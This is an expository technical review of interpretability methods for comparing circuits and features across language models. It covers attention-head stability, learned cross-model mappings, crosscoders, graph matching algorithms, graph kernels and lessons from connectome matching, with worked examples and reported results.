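They compared heads by attention pattern, meaning the table of how much each token attends to each other token. These patterns are directly comparable between models that split text into the same tokens, whereas a head's output is a vector in its own model's coordinates. If $A_h(p)$ is the pattern of head $h$ on prompt $p$, flattened into a vector, the stability of a head in run $m$ is

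$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \ne m}\;\max_{h' \text{ in run } n}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\big(A_h(p), A_{h'}(p)\big)$$

This finds the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other $N-1$ runs, then averages the similarities. The pairing is nearest-neighbour, so several heads can share a match.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were also the least stable in the other deep models. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched a head at a similar depth, though middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

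The contrast between layers may partly come from the measure. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within the same early or late layer tend to resemble one another, while heads in middle layers are more distinctive. If every head in a layer looks alike, each will have a close match in the other model, but the match is little evidence that a particular function has recurred. An auditor should check how much closer the best match is than the second best. When several candidates are about equally similar, their connections to other components may help to distinguish them, which is the idea behind graph matching.

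The scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so scores from prompts of different lengths aren't comparable. A match on attention pattern shows only that two heads read from the same token positions. They could still write different information into the residual stream.

Stability depended on how the developers trained the model. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues retrained the models with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay, shrinking the weights slightly at each step. This made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, usually with little effect on the quality of the models' text predictions. An auditor can't change how someone else trained a model, but a developer who wants findings about one model to carry over to the next could use weight decay from the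 start.

Unstable heads can still be important. In later layers, ablating the less stable heads tended to do relatively more damage, although the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream was more stable than the heads throughout, but Bali and colleagues measured its stability with a different score, which ignores rotations of the activations, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

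These results set an upper limit on how closely different models can be expected to match. If the middle-layer heads of a teacher and its student match at 0.70, they may match at least as well as those from two training runs of one architecture.

### Learning a mapping between two models

Pairing heads by similarity treats each one in isolation. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead learn a mapping from all the parts of a small model to all the parts of a larger one, and use it to predict the larger model's circuit from the smaller model's.

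The starting point is a list of importance scores, one for each head and MLP block in the small model, which comes from an attribution method such as a node-level version of EAP-IG. With $s_S$ for this list, the method multiplies it by a matrix $W$ and turns the result into a mask over the parts of the larger model:

$$\hat{s}_L = s_S W, \qquad m_L = \sigma(\hat{s}_L)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the small model has two parts, with scores of 2 and 0.5, and the larger model has three. If the rows of $W$ are (1.5, 0, −1) and (0, −2, 0), the predicted scores for the larger model's parts are 3, −1 and −2, and $\sigma$ converts these into a mask of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.12.

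The mask then controls a form of activation patching. The larger model runs on an altered prompt, and each part $j$ receives a blend of its activations from the clean and altered runs:

$$\tilde{A}^{(j)} = m_L^{(j)} A_{\text{clean}}^{(j)} + \big(1 - m_L^{(j)}\big) A_{\text{altered}}^{(j)}$$

In the example, the first part gets 95% of its clean value and the third only 12%. If the mask has picked out the parts that matter, the larger model should give nearly the same predictions as it does on the clean prompt. Training adjusts $W$ to minimise

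$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}}\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_L|}\sum_j m_L^{(j)}$$

where $|V_L|$ is the number of parts in the larger model. The first term measures how far the predictions are from the clean ones. The second is a penalty on the average mask value, without which the method could restore every part and match the clean run perfectly. For Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, $W$ maps 528 parts to 700.

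Shao and colleagues tested the method on six tasks: IOI, addition, subtraction, a multiple-choice task and two sets of science questions. In the zero-shot setting, they trained $W$ on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for the sixth. They ranked the larger model's parts by predicted score, measured faithfulness while keeping different proportions of them, and took the area under the curve of faithfulness against proportion kept. The table gives the averages over tasks, next to the results of running attribution directly on the larger model. The Qwen averages leave out addition.

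| Small model → larger model | Random mapping | Learned mapping, zero-shot | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

In the first row, the learned mapping beats direct attribution only because direct attribution failed on arithmetic. Direct attribution scored 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction, about the same as a random mapping, while the learned mapping scored 0.51 and 0.49. On the other four tasks, direct attribution averaged 0.44 and the learned mapping 0.41. Where direct attribution worked well, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the Qwen models, the learned mapping scored much lower.

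A mapping could do well without using the small model if it had only learned which parts of the larger model matter for every task. To test this, Shao and colleagues shuffled the small model's scores after training. In the 1B-to-3B pair, the average fell from 0.44 to 0.30, so most of the advantage over a random mapping depended on which parts of the small model were important. On one set of science questions, however, the shuffled scores still gave 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the real ones. Shuffling the columns of $W$, which sends each prediction to the wrong part of the larger model, lowered the average to 0.27. A fixed mapping based on relative depth scored 0.25 on every task, no better than chance.

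Replacing $W$ with a small neural network, which is a more flexible mapping, did not solve the problem. It raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 when the training and test tasks were the same, but lowered the zero-shot average from 0.44 to 0.32. The network apparently fitted the training tasks more closely but captured less of whatever the two models share more generally.

A failed transfer is weak evidence that two models work differently. On indirect object identification (IOI), mapping from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium scored 0.22 even after training on that task, compared with 1.42 for direct attribution. Yet earlier analyses that Sun and Toneva cite found that these two models share an IOI circuit. The method may miss an existing correspondence, or a list of importance scores may hold too little information to reveal it.

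Success is also limited evidence that the models share mechanisms. Training optimizes $W$ to find parts that restore the larger model's predictions, whether or not the parts it pairs do the same job. A high weight between two heads shows that the importance of one helps predict the importance of the other. An auditor would have to intervene on both heads before treating them as counterparts.

### One set of features for both models

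Features can also be paired instead of heads. One way is to learn a separate set of features for each model and then match them. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) did this for a transformer and a Mamba model, which have different architectures, and found that most features in one were similar to features in the other.

However, one model's features can't be applied directly to another. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that, among nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds, one model's features reconstructed another's activations worse than always guessing the average would, giving a negative score. It proposes that the models learn the same features but each set is rotated by an unknown amount, just as two maps of a town can agree on every distance but have north pointing in different directions.

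A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning one set of features for both models at once. As Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) describe in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, it takes the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of the two models on the same text, combines them into a single list of feature values $f$, and reconstructs both sets of activations from that list:

$$f = \text{TopK}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(x^A W_e^A + x^B W_e^B\big)\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^A = f\,W_d^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = f\,W_d^B$$

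TopK keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each feature $i$ has a direction in each model, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, so the correspondence is built in. The relative lengths of these directions show how much each model uses the feature:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use it about equally, and a value near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to model A.

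The training objective biases crosscoders towards shared features. A feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one model's. In tests on artificial data, crosscoders consistently learned shared features before features exclusive to one model. This bias is a serious problem for auditors because it makes two models look more alike than they are.

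Jiralerspong and Bricken's correction reserves some features for each model before training starts. A feature reserved for model A can't help reconstruct model B, so training doesn't push it to become shared. On the artificial data, which had 2,048 known concepts, this version recovered more of the 102 that were exclusive to one model. But it generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it labelled as exclusive. An auditor searching for differences to investigate can reasonably accept more false positives, but they make the number of exclusive features a poor measure of how different two models are.

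A crosscoder was trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with 131,072 features and 5% reserved for each model. To test whether the shared features corresponded, a direction that makes Llama flatter the user was compared with them. The closest features' directions in Qwen were then averaged and added to Qwen's activations, and Qwen became sycophantic in a very similar way. No single feature was close to the original direction, so the crosscoder had not just learned this one behaviour.

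The reserved features included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda on sensitive topics, and suppressing it made answers about Tiananmen Square more truthful. A feature in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. Across five crosscoders with different seeds or numbers of reserved features, the Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American superiority feature in four, while narrower political features appeared in only two or three.

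Most of the features exclusive to one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. The other model may also have the concept that such a feature represents, since Llama can represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a matching direction for them. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the method can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, so it is not an obvious choice for checking whether fine-tuning removed a circuit.

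### From shared features to shared circuits

A crosscoder of this kind covers one layer of each model, so it can show that both represent a concept but not that they use it in the same computation. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) learned one set of features for several vision models in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, and found shared concepts from colours and textures to whole objects. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, from largely the same group, extends the idea to circuits by learning features that span many layers of both models. The training objective favours a small number of features that preserve the models' outputs.

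For each class of image, such as "rabbit", the researchers cut each model's circuit down to the features that mattered, then took the features that appeared in both circuits. These few hundred shared features kept 89–98% of the accuracy.

Hundreds of other features existed in both models but mattered to the circuit of only one. Two models can therefore represent the same concept while only one uses it for a given decision, so comparing features alone would overstate how much their circuits have in common.

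The researchers also used the correspondence to move a class from one model to the other without further training the receiving model. This transfer is stronger evidence than overlap, because the class would be unlikely to work in the receiving model if the correspondence were wrong. But image classes are fairly simple, and a language-model behaviour such as refusing a request may not transfer as cleanly.

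### Comparing numbers in different model families

The right kind of pairing also depends on how each model organises the task. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, the Qwen models all compared numbers with a few heads, while other families spread the computation more widely. An auditor comparing two Qwen models has few candidates and could reasonably look for one-to-one pairs. Pairing each Qwen head with one head from another family would be misleading, because a group of components may do the work of that head. Shared features or a many-to-many mapping would suit that comparison better.

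The consistency within Qwen is also a reason to interpret Shao and colleagues' poor results for that family cautiously. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. A method for predicting one circuit from another can still fail on models that are organised alike on one task.

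## Pairing nodes by their wiring: graph matching

Graph matching considers all the nodes of two circuits at once and searches for the pairing that makes their connections agree best. For example, a teacher model may have a previous-token head that feeds an induction head, while its student has two heads that attend to the previous token. If only one of the student's heads feeds an induction head, that one is the more likely counterpart.

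### The matching problem

Suppose that each circuit has $n$ nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ of one circuit has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if node $i$ feeds node $j$, and a 0 otherwise. The matrix $B$ does the same for the other circuit. A permutation matrix $P$ records a pairing, with $P_{ij} = 1$ if node $i$ of circuit A has node $j$ of circuit B as its partner. Each row and each column of $P$ contains exactly one 1. The product $PBP^\top$ is then $B$ with its nodes listed in the order of their partners, and graph matching looks for the $P$ that minimises

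$$\|A - PBP^\top\|_F^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\operatorname{tr}(A^\top P B P^\top)$$

The squared norm on the left adds up the squares of all the entries. If every entry of $A$ and $B$ is 0 or 1, it counts disagreements, which are edges that exist between two nodes in one circuit but not between their partners in the other. On the right, the first two terms are the fixed numbers of edges in each circuit and the trace counts the edges that agree, so minimising disagreements is the same as maximising agreements.

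Qiao and Sussman (2021), in *iGraphMatch*, contrast graph matching with the linear assignment problem, where each possible pair has a fixed score and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment. In graph matching, the value of pairing two nodes depends on how their neighbours are paired, which makes it a quadratic assignment problem. The traditional example is choosing sites for factories, where the cost depends on the traffic between each pair of factories and the distance between their sites.

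Quadratic assignment is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no efficient algorithm that solves every case. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit can be paired with the heads of another circuit of that size in about $4 \times 10^{26}$ ways. There is no known polynomial-time algorithm even for deciding whether two graphs are identical apart from their node labels. *Seeded Graph Matching* (Fishkind, Adali and colleagues, 2018) reports finding provably optimal pairings for 30-node graphs only "with great effort", using a commercial solver. For larger graphs, analysts have to accept approximate answers.

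### A four-node example

In this invented example, each circuit has four heads:

- Circuit A has the edges A1→A2, A2→A4 and A3→A4.
- Circuit B has the edges B1→B2, B2→B4, B3→B4 and B1→B4.

An analyst has also scored how similar the heads' attention patterns are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
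| A4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Similarity alone favours A1–B1, A2–B3, A3–B2 and A4–B4, with a total of 3.1. Pairing every head with its namesake gives only 2.9.

The wiring matches better when each node is paired with its namesake. Under that pairing, all three edges of circuit A have a counterpart, and the only disagreement is the extra edge B1→B4, so the squared norm is 1. The pairing from similarity matches A2 with B3 instead. A1→A2 then has no counterpart in circuit B, because B3 does not read from B1, and B1→B2 has no counterpart in circuit A. These two additional disagreements raise the squared norm to 3.

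An analyst can combine the two kinds of evidence by maximising

$$\operatorname{tr}(A^\top P B P^\top) + \mu \operatorname{tr}(S^\top P)$$

where $S$ is the table of similarities and $\mu$ sets how much they count. With $\mu = 1$, the namesakes score 3 + 2.9 = 5.9 and the pairing from similarity scores 2 + 3.1 = 5.1. The wiring decides the result unless $\mu$ is above 5.

### The FAQ algorithm

Vogelstein and colleagues introduced a widely used approximate method in 2015 and called it FAQ, for fast approximate quadratic assignment. It replaces the search over separate pairings with a search over blends of them:

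1. Relax the problem. Allow $P$ to be any doubly stochastic matrix, which has no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. An entry of 0.3 means that two nodes are 30% paired. The usual starting point sets every entry to $1/n$.
2. Calculate the gradient of the number of agreements, $APB^\top + A^\top P B$. Its entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ measures how far the nodes that $i$ feeds are already paired with the nodes that $j$ feeds, and adds the same measure for the nodes that feed $i$ and $j$.
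3. Treat the gradient as a table of fixed scores and find the best one-to-one pairing, $Q$, with the Hungarian algorithm.
4. Move from $P$ towards $Q$, stopping at the best point on the line between them. The objective is quadratic along this line, so a formula gives that point exactly.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $P$ stops changing or the algorithm reaches a set number of rounds, such as 20.
6. Round the result to the nearest permutation matrix, using the Hungarian algorithm again.

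In the four-node example, every entry of $P$ starts at 0.25. The gradient can then reflect only how many edges each node has, because all the neighbours are equally paired with one another. For A2 and B2, which each have one incoming and one outgoing edge, it is (1 × 1 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.5. Adding their similarity of 0.6 gives 1.10. The complete table is:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
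| A1 | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A3 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| A4 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The namesake pairing now totals 5.65, slightly more than the 5.60 for the pairing from similarity. The objective rises all the way along the line to the namesake pairing, so the algorithm moves there in one step. In the next round, the gradient reflects which neighbours correspond, and the totals are further apart, at 8.9 for the namesake pairing and 8.1 for the pairing from similarity. The algorithm stops with the right pairing.

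Without the similarity scores, the first round would have ended in a tie. A1 and A3 each have one outgoing edge and no incoming ones, so swapping their partners would give the same total.

FAQ's running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes, which is manageable for a few thousand. Fishkind and colleagues cite a comparison in which FAQ was more accurate than its competitors on 94% of a standard set of quadratic assignment problems. But FAQ can stop at a pairing that is only locally the best. On 50 pairs of closely related 30-node graphs, it found the best overall pairing 23 times.

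A different relaxation minimises $\|AP - PB\|_F^2$, which equals the original objective for permutation matrices but is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. According to Qiao and Sussman, the solution is often far from any permutation, which can make the final rounding inaccurate. They suggest that the convex solution can also be a starting point for FAQ.

### Adapting the algorithm to transformer circuits

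Some pairs may be known before the search starts. In two language models with the same vocabulary, the input nodes correspond and so do the logits, and interventions may have established a few pairs of heads. Fishkind and colleagues extended FAQ to hold such pairs fixed. If the subscript 1 marks the known nodes and 2 the rest, the gradient becomes

$$A_{21}B_{21}^\top + A_{12}^\top B_{12} + A_{22}PB_{22}^\top + A_{22}^\top P B_{22}$$

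The first two terms count the connections that two candidates share with the known pairs. They give the algorithm useful information from the first round, when the other terms reflect only the number of edges. In a test on 50 pairs of 30-node graphs, two known node pairs were enough for the algorithm to find the optimum every time.

The algorithm never revises a known pair, so a wrong one can do lasting damage. Qiao and Sussman describe a safer option for doubtful pairs, using them only to set the starting point. They also describe percolation methods, which start from the known pairs and repeatedly add the candidate pairs with the most matched neighbours. These methods can stop before every node has a partner, which suits circuits that only partly correspond, but they never correct an early mistake.

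The same method works for directed edges, because $A$ and $B$ do not have to be symmetric. Their entries can be attribution scores instead of 0s and 1s, scaled within each model the same way as for weighted Jaccard overlap.

Edge direction also helps preserve layer order, since reversing the order of two connected nodes creates disagreements. But the algorithm can still pair an unconnected head in layer 2 with one in layer 20. An analyst can lower the similarity score of pairs at very different relative depths. The analyst can also give pairs of different types, such as a head and an MLP block, a score so low that the algorithm never chooses them. A strict depth rule would be a mistake for separately trained models, because the same kind of head can form in different layers.

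When two circuits differ in size, the smaller graph needs padding. Padding it with unconnected nodes can bias the match, because the algorithm treats them as real nodes without edges and tends to pair them with sparsely connected nodes in the larger graph. Fishkind and colleagues showed this effect by matching a 300-node graph to a 400-node graph with one sparse block. The algorithm paired the padding with nodes in the sparse block, although 75 of the 100 nodes there had true partners. The remedy is to write 1 for an edge, −1 for a missing edge and 0 for anything involving padding. Agreements between real nodes then add to the score, disagreements subtract from it, and padding has no effect.

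Even with this correction, the method recovered few true partners when one graph was much smaller than the other. Sometimes a wrong pairing had fewer disagreements than the true one, so a better algorithm would not have helped. This seriously limits the method's use for comparing a small student's circuit with a large teacher's.

### Matching one component to several

A permutation cannot express that two heads in a teacher share a job that one head does in its student. The fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance can, because it comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. Each node gets a mass, and a matrix $T$ records how much of each node's mass goes to each node of the other graph. As Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment for Graph Edit Distance Computation and Beyond*, define it, the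 distance is the lowest possible value of

$$\alpha\sum_{i,k} C_{ik}T_{ik} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(A_{ij}-B_{kl}\big)^2\,T_{ik}T_{jl}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are nodes of graph A, and $k$ and $l$ are nodes of graph B. $C_{ik}$ measures how dissimilar nodes $i$ and $k$ are, and $\alpha$ balances this against the wiring. The second sum is large when $T$ matches $i$ to $k$ and $j$ to $l$ but only one of the pairs $(i,j)$ and $(k,l)$ is connected. If $T$ is a permutation matrix divided by $n$, this is ordinary graph matching with a term for node similarity.

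The choice of masses affects whether the correct matching is possible. Suppose teacher heads T1 and T2 together do the work of student head S1, while T3 corresponds to S2. With equal masses, each teacher head has 1/3 and each student head has 1/2. T1 and T2 have 2/3 between them, so 1/6 has to go to S2, even though neither head corresponds to it. If the masses reflect importance instead, T1 and T2 could have 1/4 each and the other three heads 1/2 each, and the correct many-to-one matching would fit exactly. An auditor could base the masses on attribution scores.

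A split row in $T$ can mean that heads share a job, or only that the wiring fits two partners equally well. Fishkind and colleagues measure uncertainty in the matching by running their algorithm many times from random starting points and recording how often each pair appears. This gives a ranked list of candidates for each node, which an auditor can test in order by intervention.

### Graph edit distance

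Graph edit distance is the lowest total cost of edits that turn one graph into another. The permitted edits are adding or deleting an edge, adding or deleting an unconnected node, and changing a node's label. If every edit costs 1 and the labels match, the distance between the two circuits in the four-node example is 1, because deleting the edge B1→B4 makes them identical.

Every pairing of nodes implies a set of edits, namely the relabellings and edge changes needed to make the partners agree. Tang and colleagues use this to write the distance between undirected graphs as

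$$\min_P \; \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\big|A - PBP^\top\big|_{ij}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is now the cost of relabelling one node as another. The half is there because an undirected edge appears twice in an adjacency matrix, so directed circuits do not need it. For matrices of 0s and 1s, absolute differences equal squared differences. Graph edit distance is therefore graph matching with a cost for dissimilar nodes, reported as a number of edits.

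This distance is just as hard to calculate. *GRAIL* (2025) puts the limit for exact calculation at about ten nodes. Tang and colleagues approximate the distance by solving the fused Gromov–Wasserstein problem and rounding the result to several candidate pairings. Their method reduced errors by more than 80% compared with twelve other methods on four datasets. It handled graphs of over 10,000 nodes in less than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, and circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are well below that size.

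*Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) uses the name "edit distance" for a simpler measure, which adds up the differences between two circuits' edge weights and divides by the sum of each edge's larger weight. This equals 1 minus the weighted Jaccard overlap, so it requires edges that already correspond and does not search for a pairing. The paper also defines an optimal-transport distance that moves weight between edges according to their layers, heads and types. That distance tolerates small shifts in position, but it can move weight from two edges that leave the same head to edges that leave different heads, so it does not yield a consistent pairing of nodes.

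### Telling a real match from a lucky one

Graph matching always returns a pairing, even for unrelated graphs. Because it picks the best of a vast number of possible pairings, the result can look impressive by chance.

Fishkind, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *The Phantom Alignment Strength Conjecture*, score a match by its alignment strength. If $D(P)$ is the number of disagreements, $N$ is the number of places where an edge could be, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the shares of those places that contain an edge, then

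$$\text{strength}(P) = 1 - \frac{D(P)}{N\big[d_A(1-d_B) + (1-d_A)d_B\big]}$$

The denominator is the average number of disagreements over all pairings. A strength of 0 therefore means that a pairing does no better than a random one would on average, and 1 means a perfect match. The four-node example has 12 places for a directed edge, and the average pairing has 5 disagreements. Pairing the namesakes scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and the pairing from similarity scores 0.4.

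Even a score of 0.8 is weak evidence of a shared mechanism for circuits this small. With the layer order fixed, there are 15 ways to place four edges among four nodes, and 8 of them contain a complete copy of circuit A, so more than half of random circuits of this kind would match circuit A equally well.

Fishkind and colleagues call the strength that arises by chance phantom alignment strength. They conjecture that, for given numbers of known and unknown nodes and a given density of edges, it has a nearly constant value $\hat{q}$. If $\varrho$ is the true correlation between the graphs, the best match should have

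$$\text{strength} \approx \begin{cases}\varrho & \text{if } \varrho > \hat{q}, \text{ and the match is the true one}\\ \hat{q} & \text{if } \varrho \le \hat{q}, \text{ and the match is very different from the true one}\end{cases}$$

An approximate algorithm may need a correlation well above $\hat{q}$ before it finds the true match.

The conjecture suggests testing a match by generating two independent random graphs with the same numbers of nodes, edges and known pairs as the real ones, then matching them with the same algorithm. The alignment strength of the random graphs estimates $\hat{q}$, and the analyst trusts the real match only if its alignment strength is clearly higher. The known pairs should not count towards either score, because they agree more than expected by chance.

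In simulations without known pairs, $\hat{q}$ was roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. With half of the possible edges present, the fitted curve gives about 0.16 for 500 nodes and 0.07 for 4,000. In small graphs $\hat{q}$ was much higher, averaging about 0.44 with 15 unknown nodes and 15 known ones, and it varied widely between trials. The conjecture therefore covers only graphs with at least about 300 unknown nodes, which is more than many published circuits contain.

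The test also worked on real data. Fishkind and colleagues matched networks of emails between the same 184 Enron employees in three different weeks. The further a match scored above the phantom level, the more employees it had paired correctly. But the conjecture remains unproved, and its exact form failed when the graphs consisted of blocks with different densities. Some nodes in those graphs were as likely as each other to connect to any given node, so their wiring could be used to tell them apart only if the two graphs' edges were correlated.

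Transformer circuits have a similar structure, since their layers limit which nodes can connect and some components have far more edges than others. Fishkind and colleagues propose random graphs that keep the block structure. The equivalent for a circuit is to shuffle its edges while preserving the layer order and the number of edges into and out of each node. The auditor then rematches each shuffled circuit from scratch and compares the resulting scores with the real circuit's score. Reusing the original pairing on the shuffled circuits would show how well an average pairing does rather than the best one. The similarity scores stay fixed throughout, so the comparison shows how much the wiring adds to them.

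### Comparing graphs without pairing nodes

An auditor who only wants to know whether two circuits have a similar overall shape can use a graph kernel, which summarises each graph as a list of numbers and scores how similar the lists are. The Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, for example, labels each node, repeatedly extends each label with the labels of the node's neighbours, and counts how often each resulting label occurs.

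Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, tested several such summaries on GPT-2 small. Each node was the residual stream at one layer and token position. They patched every node on many IOI prompts and linked two nodes if their patching effects rose and fell together across prompts, keeping the five strongest links from each node. They then trained a classifier to identify from the graph alone which of two ways of altering the prompts had produced it.

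| Information given to the classifier | Original pair of alterations | Pair with equal name counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the link in each position | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weisfeiler–Lehman label counts | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| Links reassigned at random | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Patching effects without a graph | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Surface features of the prompts | 1.000 | 0.550 |

Chance performance is 0.5. In the original comparison, counting names in the prompts worked as well as the best graph summary, so the graphs' success didn't show anything about mechanisms. The second comparison removed that shortcut, and the graphs still allowed perfect classification. The raw patching effects did too, so building a graph compressed the information without improving the result.

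These summaries still partly depend on pairing nodes. Recording each link by position requires every graph to have the same nodes, and the Weisfeiler–Lehman labels include the layer and token position. The study repeated its tests on DistilGPT-2, a six-layer distilled model, where the signed links again scored 1.000 but the label counts fell to 0.688. It did not compare circuits between the two models.

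Motif analysis, a method from systems biology, counts small wiring patterns and checks which are more common than in randomised graphs. One such pattern is the feedforward loop, in which X feeds Z both directly and through Y. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for exploring models' internals, lists Michael J. Kenney's tool Circuit-Motifs, which applies this analysis to attribution graphs. Other work uses a graph's shape to judge a model's output. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier on structural summaries to predict whether a reasoning step is correct. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses measures such as longest path, edge density and the proportions of three-node patterns.

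In an audit, motif counts can exaggerate small differences between circuits and miss large ones. In the four-node example, circuit B contains one feedforward loop and circuit A contains none, although they differ by a single edge. Two unrelated circuits may also have similar counts, because transformer components can feed only later ones, which makes cycles impossible and feedforward loops easy to form whatever the task. A large difference in counts is a reason to look more closely, but similar counts do not show which parts correspond or whether they do the same job.

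### Graph matching on language models

No published study seems to have applied full graph matching to circuits extracted from two language models. The closest work leaves out either the wiring or the circuits. Shao and colleagues' mapping between models uses each component's importance but not the connections between components. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) searches for permutations that align two transformers, and pairs heads while ignoring arbitrary differences in their internal coordinates, but it matches the weights of whole networks rather than the circuits for particular tasks.

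*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports 52–82% "structural similarity" between circuits in different model families. This is weak evidence of matching wiring because the circuits omit attention heads, and their nodes are features learned separately for each model, with no built-in correspondence across models.

Unstable extraction is a more plausible reason for this gap than computing time, since the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models that Shao and colleagues studied have only 700 and 1,056 heads and MLP blocks. The overlap of 0.385 between circuits from repeated extractions on Pythia-1.4b means they shared about 56% of their edges. Even with every node correctly paired, their alignment strength would be only about 0.54. Pythia-1.4b has about 410 nodes, and the fitted curve for the sparsest graphs that Fishkind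 and colleagues simulated suggests a phantom level of at least 0.25 at that size. Circuits from two different models would have to score between these two rough figures, which leaves little room to recognise a true match. Keeping only the edges that appear in most extractions would raise the upper figure.

Redundant components are another obstacle. Backup heads that read from and write to the same places resemble the statistical twins in the simulations, so an auditor may not be able to tell them apart by wiring alone. The auditor could instead group such heads and match the groups rather than the individual heads.

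Separately trained models also have no known correct pairing to check against. Graph-matching researchers usually test their methods on cases where they know the answer. *A Provably Convergent and Practical Algorithm for Gromov–Wasserstein Optimal Transport* (2026), for instance, uses pairs of graphs that are identical except for a hidden reordering and, in some cases, added noise. An auditor could run a realistic version of this test by extracting circuits from a parent model and a lightly fine-tuned copy, hiding the numbering of the copy's heads, and counting how many the algorithm pairs correctly. If it fails this test, its pairings for separately trained models deserve little trust.

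## What matching the wiring of real brains has shown

Neuroscientists can check how well matching by wiring works, because they often know which neurons in two nervous systems correspond. They can recognise many neurons by position and shape, whereas nobody knows in advance which parts of two separately trained language models correspond. To make a connectome, a map of a nervous system's wiring, they image the tissue layer by layer with an electron microscope, trace each neuron through the images and record its synapses, the contacts through which it signals to other neurons. Each neuron is a node, and the weight of an edge is usually the number of synapses between the two neurons. Comparative connectomics compares these maps between the two sides of one brain, between individuals, or between species.

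### Match classes before individuals

Neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* connect through chemical synapses, which release signalling molecules, and electrical synapses, which pass current directly. These form two networks of the same 279 neurons, so each neuron's correct partner is itself in the other network. Fishkind and colleagues hid the neurons' labels and tested whether their version of FAQ could recover them. Even with 200 known pairs, it matched only about 16% of the other 79 neurons correctly, compared with about 1% by chance. When they ran it 50 times from random starting points with 20 known pairs, the correct partner was among the 20 most frequent candidates for nearly 20% of neurons, compared with about 8% by chance.

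The same algorithm did much better at matching 1,382 English Wikipedia articles to their French versions by their links, where 50 known pairs were enough to match more than half of the rest. The worm's two networks are harder to match because they differ more. Chen, Vogelstein and colleagues (2018) count 2,194 chemical connections but 514 electrical ones in *A Joint Graph Inference Case Study*, and 26 neurons have no electrical connections. Since both networks come from one reference wiring diagram, the 16% does not measure how much one worm differs from another. A closer parallel in a transformer would be trying to match heads by comparing their query connections with their value connections.

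Fishkind and colleagues then counted a match as correct if it paired a neuron with any neuron of the same class (sensory, motor or interneuron). The algorithm did much better by this standard, and they concluded that the two networks resemble each other at the level of classes, not individual neurons. Part of the improvement comes from the looser standard itself, because with only three classes, random pairing would get about 35% right.

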